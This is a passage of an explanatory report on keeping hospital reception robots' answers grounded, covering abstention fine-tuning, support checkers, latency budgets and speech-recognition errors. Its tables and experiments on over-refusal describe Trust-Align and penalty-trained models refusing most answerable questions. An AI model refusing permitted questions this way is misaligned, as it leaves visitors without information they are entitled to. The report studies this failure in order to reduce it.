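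Fine-tuning takes more work than a new decoding rule, but it can teach a model to abstain. The simplest kind shows the model questions with good answers to imitate. *Preference training* shows it a better and a worse answer to the same question. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early imitation method in *R-Tuning*. They had a model answer training questions and sorted the questions by whether it got them right. They then added "I am sure" to the reference answers for the questions it got right and "I am unsure" to the others, and trained the model on these labelled answers. The model became better at separating what it knew from what it didn't.

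This training, like penalties for wrong answers, doesn't teach a model to keep to its sheet, and neither does some newer work. *TIAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain, but leaves for future research the question of whether the supplied context is sufficient.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models to prefer the context. They took facts from a public database, had GPT-4 write passages around them, and replaced some of the facts with false ones. One passage made the footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. Asked for the head of state of Moore's country, the preferred answer was Komšić and the rejected one was Charles III. The training minimises this quantity for each pair:

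−log σ(β × [log(π(*f*)/π₀(*f*)) − log(π(*s*)/π₀(*s*))])

Here *f* is the answer faithful to the passage and *s* is the stubborn one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The quantity falls as *f* gains probability relative to *s*.

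On questions that depended on one altered fact, Llama 3 8B followed the passage 69.7 percent of the time after this training, up from 35.8 percent. Training it to imitate the faithful answers, without showing it the rejected ones, raised the rate to only 36.9 percent. Every training passage contained an answer, so the model saw no examples of when to abstain. It also learned to follow passages that were false, so a robot given an outdated brochure is more likely to repeat its errors.

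### Adding examples with no answer

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, a training method that uses 19,000 questions with retrieved documents. The preferred response gives the answer and cites the documents if they contain it, and refuses if they don't. The rejected responses are real mistakes by a smaller model, including invented answers, needless refusals and bad citations.

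The refusals were essential. When Llama 3 8B was trained without the unanswerable questions, it answered every question in one test, although the documents supported an answer to only 64 percent of them. When it was trained with the unanswerable questions, it answered 56 percent of the test questions.

Training of this kind can go too far. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied Trust-Align to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with its own method. The table gives the percentage of questions each version handled correctly on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one passage.

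| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answer in the passages | Answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Imitation of good answers | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Trust-Align | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 |

The Trust-Align version refused so often that it would be useless at a reception desk. The developers of a competing method made this comparison, but it shows why a supplier's abstention rate means little without the false-refusal rate.

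To build GRACE's training data, Zhao and colleagues ran several search programs on each question. For half of the examples, they made sure the results included the supporting passage, and for the other half they replaced it with a distracting one. The training needed only 2,000 annotated questions. A program gives the model half a point for using the right format and one point for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. The model can earn more, for quoting the right sentences and answering correctly, only if it correctly judges the evidence sufficient.

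On questions about research papers, correct handling of missing answers rose from 42.2 to 74.9 percent, while correct answers fell from 78.8 to 74.3 percent. A drawback for robots is that GRACE may still output a guess, with a disclaimer, when it classifies the evidence as insufficient. It marks such responses in a fixed format, so the robot's software could detect them and give the fallback reply instead.

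### The same question with and without its answer

In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest method for making a reception robot keep to its context. They put each question to a model twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with the deciding fact removed or replaced. For the invented hospital, one version of the sheet would include "Radiology is on the second floor" and the other would omit it. A program then scores the response.

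| Response | Answer is in the passage | Answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

This scheme penalises a correct answer that comes from the model's built-in knowledge, unlike a test that rewards guessing. But when the passage contains the fact, it ranks a wrong answer above a false refusal, an order a hospital might want to reverse.

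Averaged over the four parts of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7 percent of questions whose answers were missing from the passage before training and 13.8 percent afterwards. False refusals rose from 8.7 to 11.7 percent. The untrained model did far worse than in Setiawan's tests, where it almost always abstained. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues left most of each passage intact, so it still seemed likely to contain the answer.

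The choice of training examples affects which questions a model refuses. In one experiment, the answerable questions came from one collection and the unanswerable ones from another. The model apparently learned to recognise the collection, and it refused 95.6 percent of answerable questions like those in the unanswerable collection. A hospital could make the same mistake by training on answerable questions about the café and unanswerable ones about radiology. The robot might then keep refusing to say where radiology is, even after staff had added it to the sheet. Equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples worked best.

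### Side effects

False refusals are the best-documented side effect, and the scoring can produce them suddenly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment with the kind of penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed, using school mathematics problems with no supplied context. A small model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so abstaining should score better on average than guessing once the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At 80 percent of that penalty, the model abstained on 3 percent of problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had earlier solved in all eight attempts.

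The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for refusing to answer if the model refuses too often or too rarely during training. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) recommends adding irrelevant passages to answerable examples, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever the context contains them.

It is less clear whether abstention carries over to new subjects. The R-Tuning paper found that it did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later work in which it transferred poorly, and other work in which fine-tuning weakened a model's existing ability to abstain. An operator who fine-tunes a model for another reason, such as giving the robot a personality, should therefore test abstention again.

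Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, such as its refusal to give dangerous advice. Zhang and colleagues found little change in mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions, but they did not test safety or conversation. Fine-tuning may also make the model's conversation stiff. A model trained only on factual questions and refusals could answer "Good morning" with "I don't know". Mixing ordinary conversation and safety examples into the training data is sensible, but the operator still has to test the result.

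### When the effort is worth it

An operator should first try newer models that run on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model both answered a question when it had the information and abstained when it didn't. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45 to 75 percent with training. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, also reached 75 percent without that training when it reasoned at length before answering. It scored 63 percent without the long reasoning, so a robot that has to reply quickly would lose part of the advantage.

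A stronger model here is one that scores higher on this kind of test, and it may not be the larger one. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 44 percent in its reasoning mode and 65 percent without it.

If a newer model makes few enough errors on the operator's own questions, both with the facts present and with them removed, the operator should use it and skip the training. If no suitable model does, perhaps because of the hardware or the language visitors speak, the choice of method should depend on the kind of errors that remain. When the robot contradicts a correct sheet, a decoding method is worth trying first because it needs no training data. When it answers questions that the sheet doesn't cover, training on paired examples is the better choice.

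Training makes the most sense for a supplier that puts the same model into many buildings and can afford to retrain when it changes models. For a single reception desk with a short fact sheet, approved answers will usually be cheaper and safer.

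## Checking an answer before it is spoken

A support checker tests an answer after the model has written it and before the robot says it. It needs only the question, the answer and the facts, so an operator can usually add one to any model, including a hosted model that can't be retrained.

### From a written answer to a decision

Suppose someone asks the robot in the invented hospital how to get to radiology, and the model writes "The lift is to the left of the entrance and takes you up to radiology." The checker first splits this into two claims, that the lift is to the left of the entrance and that it goes to radiology. This step requires the visitor's question, because an answer like "Yes, until four" isn't a complete claim on its own.

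Next, the checker finds the text relevant to each claim. It can read all of a two-sentence sheet, but it has to search a large document store again, using the claim as the query. The text should include live facts such as the time, but not visitors' remarks or the robot's earlier replies, which don't count as evidence.

The checker then scores each claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked an open model whether the source supported the claim and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

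support score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They accepted claims that scored at least 0.5. In the hospital, the claim about the lift's position should score close to 1 and the claim about radiology close to 0.

If every claim passes, the robot speaks the answer. If a claim fails, the software can delete it, replace it with text from the source, have a model rewrite it, or drop the whole answer and give the fallback reply. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the first three options on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting kept the supported one. Replacement sometimes went wrong; in one case, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its confusing menu.

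One judge model found unsupported content in 93.6 percent of the original answers, 54.4 percent after deletion and 65.2 percent after rewriting. Rewriting kept 80 percent of the text, and deletion kept 64 percent. Two other judge models ranked the methods in the same order but gave widely different estimates of the size of the effect.

The fallback reply is usually the best choice for a robot that answers in one or two sentences. Deleting the claim about radiology would leave only the lift's location, which would mislead someone looking for radiology. Greetings and the fallback reply should skip the checker, because staff have already approved them and the fact sheet doesn't contain them.

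### The main kinds of checker

An *entailment classifier* is a fairly small model that labels a claim as supported by a source, contradicted by it, or neither. "Radiology is on the second floor" is neither, because the sheet doesn't give radiology's location. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, built a checker called HaluGate that treats such claims as less serious than contradictions, but a hospital should block both.

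A *token-level detector* labels each word or part of a word in the answer as supported or unsupported. HaluGate runs such a detector, then checks the flagged words with an entailment classifier. On its own, the detector missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two together. The detector in *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each word, since supported words should depend on them more than unsupported words do. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hosted service may not give.

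A judge model can do the same job when prompted to check whether the source supports the claim. Since early 2026, several companies have also sold *decision models*, which return a choice and a probability without writing any text.

*Self-consistency* means having the model answer the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists it among the main types of detection method. Self-consistency would have caught DeepSeek-V3 giving three different dates for the same birthday. However, it doesn't compare the answers with the fact sheet, so a model that wrongly puts radiology on the second floor all five times will pass. The visitor also has to wait for all five answers.

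### How accurate they are

Two projects from 2024, RAGTruth and MiniCheck, are still reference points. RAGTruth is a collection of language model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes RAGTruth's three test sets of 900 answers each, covering questions, news summaries and descriptions written from data. MiniCheck is a small checker that was trained on artificial examples and matched GPT-4 at the task. Its developers also released LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that now has 29,320 test claims from 11 collections, including RAGTruth.

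The benchmark uses *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50 percent. The first three scores in the table come from *ThinknCheck* (2026) and the last two from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

| Checker | Kind | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge model | 75.9% |
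| MiniCheck-7B | Small trained checker | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck-1B | Smaller trained checker that reasons first | 78.1% |
| Nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |

Progress has been slow, and the differences between the top scores are too small to matter. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, estimate that its score is uncertain by about plus or minus one point. Results also vary widely with the kind of text, which the averages don't show. GauntletScore caught 91 percent of the unsupported claims from RAGTruth and accepted 85 percent of the supported ones. On a collection of long answers to experts' questions, both figures were about 60 percent.

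Two checkers with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 claims to Jev, a decision model, and to GPT-6 Astra. Their balanced accuracy was 73.3 and 73.8 percent, but Jev accepted 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1 percent. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. Either would be cheap enough for a single reception desk, so the operator should compare how many unsupported claims each accepts and how long each takes.

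The human labels have errors too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many unsupported passages unmarked, so some detections counted as false alarms are correct. None of these tests used a robot's spoken answers, which are shorter and depend more on the conversation.

### What happens to a thousand answers

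Suppose a robot's model writes 1,000 answers and 80 of them are unsupported. That 8 percent rate is plausible. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test of document summaries in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent.

We now add a checker that catches 80 percent of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. These rates are close to those of Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector, which caught 78.5 percent of the faulty answers in RAGTruth and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones.

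The checker stops 64 of the 80 unsupported answers and misses 16. It also blocks 92 of the 920 good answers. The robot therefore speaks 844 of the 1,000 answers, and 16 of those, or 1.9 percent, are unsupported. Without the checker, 8 percent would be. But only 64 of the 156 answers the checker blocks, or 41 percent, are unsupported. For the other 92, a visitor hears that the robot doesn't have the information when its answer was fine.

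On RAGTruth, 81 percent of the same detector's alarms were correct, because about a third of the answers in that test were faulty. A supplier's figure like that may be accurate for the test, but the operator will see a much lower one. The share of correct alarms also falls as the answering model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were unsupported, the example checker would stop 16 of them and block 98 good answers, so only 14 percent of its alarms would be correct.

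The operator can change the balance by raising or lowering the threshold an answer's score must reach. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Unsupported answers stopped | Unsupported answers missed | Good answers blocked | Unsupported share of spoken answers | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 60%, wrongly flags 5%) | 48 | 32 | 46 | 3.5% | 51% |
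| Middle (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 64 | 16 | 92 | 1.9% | 41% |
| High (catches 95%, wrongly flags 30%) | 76 | 4 | 276 | 0.6% | 22% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle stops 16 more unsupported answers but blocks 46 more good ones, or about three good answers for each unsupported one. Raising it from middle to high stops only 12 more unsupported answers and blocks 184 more good ones, or about 15 for each. The high threshold therefore makes sense only if an unsupported answer is at least 15 times as harmful as a false refusal. That may be true of advice about medication but is unlikely to be true of answers about the café's menu, so a robot could use different thresholds for different subjects.

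Catching more unsupported claims can also produce many more false flags. When Mulakkayala and colleagues raised their checker's threshold for single claims from 0.1 to 0.9, it caught 91 percent of the unsupported claims instead of 79 percent. The change added 146 correct flags and 1,119 false ones.

Another good reason to keep a robot's answers short is that each claim can trigger a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 10 percent of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will block an answer with three supported claims 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). The answers in Mulakkayala and colleagues' experiment averaged more than eight claims each. Their detector wrongly sent 176 clean answers for repair, and the system edited 83.5 percent of them.

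### How long a visitor will wait

A robot can't correct a spoken sentence the way a chatbot can correct one on the screen, because the visitor has already heard it and may be acting on it. The system therefore has to check each answer before the robot speaks, which makes the visitor wait.

People expect quick replies in conversation. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was at most a fifth of a second. People will wait longer for a machine, but only a little. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives the long-standing rules of thumb that people keep their flow of thought through a delay of about one second and that a pause of about four seconds can disrupt a conversation.

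The robot head Kim in Stuttgart had trouble with this even without a checker. It spent 14 days in total across three sites in May and June 2025. Visitors switched a microphone on to ask a question and off when they had finished. Kim then showed a thinking expression while separate programs transcribed the question, wrote an answer, turned it into speech and calculated matching lip movements.

Of the 49 people who filled in the questionnaire, 10 complained about slow replies, and others may have found them slow without mentioning it. Heisler and colleagues don't report how long the replies took. Visitors still rated the robot's usefulness at an average of 7.0 out of 10 at the tourist office, 5.5 at the building authority and 7.7 at the library.

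In *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot*, Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026) cite reply times of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for earlier systems on robots such as Pepper. They consider one to two seconds acceptable.

### A time budget

The time budget below starts when the visitor stops talking and ends when the robot starts answering. The times for speech recognition, the model's first word and speech synthesis come from *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which sets a target of about one second for medical phone agents. The checking times come from vLLM.

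A checker also delays speech because it has to wait for a complete sentence. Without a checker, speech synthesis can begin while the model is still writing. The budget allows 0.4 seconds for this wait, assuming a 20-token sentence and a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

| Stage | No checker | Small classifiers | Judge model on a local computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the end of the question and transcribe it | 0.15–0.3 s | 0.15–0.3 s | 0.15–0.3 s |
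| Model writes its first word | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Model finishes its first sentence | – | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Check the sentence | – | 0.08–0.16 s | 0.5–2 s |
| Speech synthesis starts | 0.1–0.2 s | 0.1–0.2 s | 0.1–0.2 s |
| **Total** | **0.75–1.0 s** | **1.2–1.6 s** | **1.7–3.4 s** |

With small classifiers, most of the extra time is spent waiting for the sentence rather than checking it. The vLLM project estimates that a hosted GPT-4 judge takes two to five seconds, which would often bring the total to more than four seconds. That estimate dates from 2025 and the project was promoting an alternative, so a builder should time current judge models before ruling them out. Classifiers also take longer when the source text is longer. HaluGate's detector took about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

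Real systems often miss such targets. Popoca Moran and colleagues played a recording of one side of a price negotiation to three voice agents and measured the wait from the listener's side. The median wait was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. When an agent had to call another program in the middle of a reply, the wait grew by 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, and a call to a hosted checker could plausibly add about as much. For two of the agents, the delay reported by their own software understated the real wait by 9 and 22 percent. A builder should therefore measure the delay with a microphone where the visitor stands.

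If the model tries again after a rejected answer, the robot has to repeat the writing and checking, which adds about another second even with small classifiers. One retry may be tolerable, but after that the robot should give the fallback reply.

### Checking sentence by sentence

The robot can start speaking as soon as its first sentence passes the check, and check the second sentence while it says the first. A sentence usually takes several seconds to say, so visitors won't notice the later checks.

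If the system checks each sentence just before the robot speaks it, the second sentence may fail after the robot has spoken the first. The robot could then say "There are two ways to get to radiology" and stop without describing either. The prompt should therefore tell the model to put the answer in the first sentence and to make each sentence complete in itself. The checker also needs the earlier sentences to work out what words like "it" refer to. For a robot limited to one or two short sentences, checking the whole answer at once is simpler and only slightly slower. Checking by sentence is more useful for a museum guide that talks at length.

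Checking an answer before it is spoken is harder with speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce sound directly. Studerus and colleagues warn that developers have less control over the exact words. A check may still be possible, because in *Souffleur* (2026), a voice system built on such a model, the text of each reply arrived before its audio. Software could hold back the audio until the text had passed the check.

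Some checkers work earlier, while the model is choosing each word. *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article based on Leon Beccard's master's thesis at Technische Universität Wien, describes a simple program that blocks any number missing from the source. In tests on summaries, the program cut made-up numbers written as digits by 65 to 86 percent, depending on the model, and added 5 to 9 percent to the running time. In the hospital example, it would block "open until 5". It would not block "closes at 9", because 9 is on the sheet, and it might miss a time written in words, such as "five o'clock". It would also block a correct calculation such as "closes in 40 minutes".

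A neural detector in the same project, which had to judge unfinished answers, was much less successful. It significantly reduced hallucinations in only one of three models, by 27 percent, and added an average of 72 seconds per text.

### Filling the silence

The robot can also make the wait feel shorter. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to virtual-reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Their experience got worse when the delay was longer than four seconds. Replies seemed quicker when the character made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see", especially when the wait was long. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect.

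In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) tested gestures, spoken fillers and loading icons separately with 18 people, also in virtual reality. Thinking gestures made the character seem more lifelike than a loading icon did. Kim drew complaints despite having a thinking expression, so a gesture probably can't make up for a long delay.

A filler must not give away an answer that the checker hasn't approved. "Let me check" is safe if the software really is checking something, but "Yes, of course" is unsafe because the rest of the answer may fail the check.

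### Checking only the risky answers

Many replies contain no facts worth checking. HaluGate first runs a classifier, which takes about 12 milliseconds, to decide whether a question calls for a factual answer. If it doesn't, HaluGate skips the slower checks. The classifier was right 96.4 percent of the time on its developers' validation data.

It is safer for a robot to decide whether to check an answer by looking at the answer than by looking at the question. "We are hungry" is not a factual question, but it led ARI to tell people to fast before their appointments. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that errors occur mainly in names, times and quantities, so a simple program could send every answer containing one of these to the checker. A hospital should also check anything about food, medicine, symptoms, appointments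 or directions, because an answer like "You should fast before your visit" contains no name, time or quantity.

If answers are short and the checker is fast, it may be simplest to check everything except approved sentences. Checking selectively makes more sense when the checker is a slow judge model and much of the conversation is jokes or small talk.

The checker also has to work in the visitors' languages. People spoke to Kim in German, English, French, Turkish, Korean and at least ten other languages. LettucePrevent's neural detector was trained only on English, and an English test score is weak evidence of how well a checker will compare a Turkish answer with a German fact sheet.

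### The grounded observer

Some robots already have a second program that reviews the model's replies, but it doesn't check whether they are factually supported. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot for children that screens live replies for unsafe content and has the model write a new reply when it finds some, but this screening would not catch an invented fact that is harmless.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024), in *A Grounded Observer Framework for Establishing Guardrails for Foundation Models*, designed the *grounded observer* to keep a model's behaviour within rules that a developer can read and change. Despite its name, it does not check facts. Software measures features of each proposed reply, such as its length, and compares them with the rules. A second language model turns any violations into instructions, such as to be briefer. If a violation is small, the robot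 still uses the reply and the instruction applies to the next one, but if it is serious, the model has to write a new reply.

They tested the observer on small talk, with rules for brevity, tone, specificity and coherence, and a measure of whether the reply sounded like an offer of help. In 50 written conversations, the observer gave advice for later replies in 42.4 percent of cases and required a new reply in 5.6 percent. Then 25 volunteers talked to Jibo, a small table-top robot, with and without the observer. Without the observer, 21 of them were dissatisfied with what the robot said, and many found it long-winded and too eager to help. When the observer was used, 23 described the robot's replies as relevant, natural or human-like.

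The study gives good evidence that a second program can improve a robot's manner during a live conversation. But none of the rules checks a reply against a source of facts. "The café is open until five" is short, pleasant and on topic, so it would probably pass even if it were false. The specificity rule favours replies with fewer names and descriptive words, so it might discourage some invented details, but it would discourage correct ones as well.

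A builder could add a support checker to this framework as another rule, but some settings that suited small talk would have to change. Ramnauth and colleagues asked for new replies sparingly, and partly at random, to keep the conversation moving, and they allowed up to three attempts. An unsupported claim about the hospital should never get through at random, and three attempts would keep a visitor waiting too long.

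## Errors that begin with hearing, seeing and the robot's account of itself

A support checker compares an answer with the supplied context, so it can't catch a mistake in the context itself. Suppose a heart patient asks the robot in the invented hospital, "Is the cath lab still open?" (A cath lab is where doctors examine the heart through a thin tube.) The speech recogniser transcribes this as "Is the café still open?" The model compares the café's hours with the time, 13:20, and answers, "Yes, it's open until four." The checker finds the closing time on the sheet and approves the answer. The patient is left thinking that the cath lab closes at four, though nobody at the hospital gave that time for the lab.

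The robot answered the wrong question, but the sheet supports its claim, so this isn't a hallucination in the sense used so far. Something similar seems to have happened to a robot built by Walker, Ultes and Lison (2023), in *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction*. One transcript reads "what furniture store in the sick room", and the robot replied that there was no furniture store there. The person had probably asked what furniture was in the room, and the robot's records listed a chair and a sofa.

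Better facts don't fix speech recognition errors. In *The Need for Grounding in LLM-based Dialogue Systems*, Jokinen (2024) lists speech recognition among the problems in robot dialogue but sets it aside because the remedies lie outside the knowledge base.

### Misheard words

The usual measure of a recogniser is its *word error rate*:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken

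"Is the cath lab still open?" has six words. The recogniser replaced one and left out another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. The rate would be the same if the recogniser had produced "Is that cath lab open?", which wouldn't have misled the robot.

Error rates also depend on who is speaking. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the large-v3 version of Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI. Its error rate was 3.5 percent on a standard English test and 31.8 percent on real Malaysian speech, which often mixes languages. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. All six had error rates 6 to 10 points higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, than for other speakers.

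Robot studies can hide speech recognition errors by excluding the people whose speech the software misrecognizes. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, excluded five of their 70 recruits because the speech software had trouble with their accents. A robot in a public building has to serve people with those accents too.

The simplest remedy is for the robot to name the subject in its answer. "Yes, the café is open until four" takes hardly any longer to say than "Yes, it's open until four", and it gives the patient a chance to notice the mistake. If the recogniser's confidence is low, the robot should ask "Did you ask about the café?" before answering.

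Many recognisers also accept a list of words to expect. The builder should include the names of places that are missing from the fact sheet, such as the cath lab and radiology, because a list containing only "café" and "lift" would make the recogniser more likely to transcribe other place names as one of those two.

Walker and colleagues' robot repaired one mishearing well. A participant asked about Lisa's office, and the transcript read "lashes office". The robot replied that it had no such place in its observations, but that they had been to "Lisa's office".

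### Questions cut off at a pause

A recogniser usually treats a short silence as the end of a question. People with dementia often pause mid-sentence to find a word, and ARI, the robot in the memory clinic, interrupted them when they did. The same thing happened to some visitors at the Warsaw exhibition. Mei and colleagues found that Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing when people with aphasia paused for a long time, so the researchers had to use a different model.

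Waiting longer helps, but it makes everyone wait after every question. Addlesee and colleagues instead had the language model judge whether the sentence was complete and, if it wasn't, ask for the rest. When someone said "Name a song by...", ARI asked "By who?" and the person said "Queen".

They tested this on 250 interrupted questions. For each one, 12 people had written the short question they would ask, and a model succeeded if its question word ("who", "where" and so on) matched one of theirs. Vicuna-13B, the model on ARI, succeeded 11.7 percent of the time when given only the fragment, and 87 percent when the prompt also included worked examples and the reasoning behind them.

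This doesn't help when the fragment is already a complete question. A visitor may ask "Is the café open", pause, and add "on Sundays?" The software should therefore keep listening until the robot starts to speak, and discard the prepared answer if the visitor keeps talking.

### Text invented from noise and silence

Recognisers can also output words that nobody said. Speech researchers call this hallucination too, but the term "invented text" avoids confusion with the language model's errors.

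Whisper is prone to hallucination because it works much like the model that writes the robot's answers. One part turns sound into numbers, and the other writes likely text based on those numbers and the words it has already written. When the sound contains no speech, the second part tends to write something anyway. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) showed that Whisper's internal state contains the information needed to stay silent. A simple classifier that read this state could separate the study's speech clips from the others almost perfectly, but Whisper still wrote words for most of the clips without speech.

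Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *Careless Whisper*. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews through Whisper and found invented phrases or sentences in 1.4 percent of them. They judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful, for example because the added text described violence or a made-up illness. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer.

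Newer tests use non-speech sound, which a robot's microphone will pick up all day. The table combines results from Zolkepli, from Borodin and colleagues, and from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026). The three used different sounds, so rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

| Recogniser | Sounds | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Quiet room (Zolkepli) | 61.9% |
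| Whisper large-v3 | Music (Zolkepli) | 97.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Silence, noise and music (Borodin) | 77.0% |
| Canary-1B | Same | 77.5% |
| wav2vec2-large | Same | 14.4% |
| Conformer-RNN-T | Same | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise (*Whisper-Aware LLM*) | 25.2% |
| Funasr-ASR | Same | 29.3% |

Conformer-RNN-T also made slightly fewer errors than Whisper on clear English speech, so a builder doesn't always have to give up accuracy to get a recogniser that hallucinates less. But Whisper covers 99 languages, and people download it about 4.6 million times a month, roughly eight times as often as the next most downloaded open recogniser.

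Transcripts of real speech also contain invented text. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 difficult clips from company conference calls. Between 21 and 44 percent of the transcripts contained invented text. Those rates are much higher than normal because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

The inventions were repetitive. On average, a recogniser's ten most common inventions made up 55 percent of its total, and "you", "thank you", "okay" and "yes" were among the most frequent overall. Filtering these phrases out would discard real answers, because visitors also say "yes" and "okay" when the robot asks "Did you ask about the café?" If the phrases stay in, the robot could mistake the noise of a passing trolley for a visitor's confirmation. A touchscreen button is safer for important confirmations.

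### Stopping invented text without ignoring people

The standard remedy is a speech detector, a small program that checks each sound for speech before it reaches the recogniser. Borodin and colleagues found that a small version of Whisper wrote words for 96.2 percent of clips without speech. Putting a detector called FireRedVAD in front of it cut this to 1.3 percent. At that setting, the system lost no more than 10 percent of the clips with speech.

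Other detectors do worse. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that the widely used Silero detector correctly classified only 61 percent of the clips in a collection of everyday noises. Suppose a robot's microphone picks up 200 sounds a day that aren't speech. At the 77 percent rate in the table, Whisper large-v3 would turn 154 of them into words. A detector that wrongly let through 39 percent of the sounds would reduce that to about 60, and one as good as FireRedVAD was in the test would reduce it to about 3. The builder should therefore record an ordinary day in the entrance hall and test the detector on the recording.

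How the software uses the detector also matters. On long recordings, a faster version of Whisper produced 62 invented words per minute in the gaps between speech. Muting the gaps raised this to 81, while cutting the recording into separate pieces of speech reduced it to 5 and also lowered the word error rate.

Developers can train or adjust the recogniser to write less, but it may then miss what people say. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included sounds without speech. It wrote words for 9.3 percent of such sounds, compared with 89.9 percent for large-v3, but it recognised 41.1 percent of phrases that people said, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. One adjustment that Borodin and colleagues tried made Whisper return nothing for 8 percent of clear speech, 42.7 percent of speech in loud noise and 38.7 percent of accented speech.

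Zolkepli got better results by also training on clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The share of quiet-room clips with invented words fell from 61.9 to 2.4 percent, and recognition of real phrases rose to 82.7 percent. This version still wrote words for almost half of a set of real recordings without voices, so a speech detector is still needed.

### When visitors talk to each other

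Patients usually came to the memory clinic with someone, so ARI had to work out whether a remark was meant for it. In one conversation, a patient asked "What time is my appointment?" and the companion answered that it was at 10. ARI had no access to appointment times, so if it had replied, it could only have interrupted to say it didn't know or made up a time.

Addlesee and colleagues labelled recordings from the hospital to show whom each speaker was addressing and whether the speaker was looking at ARI. They then prompted Vicuna-13B to decide whether each remark was meant for the robot or the other person.

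| | Conversation text only | Text and where the speaker was looking |
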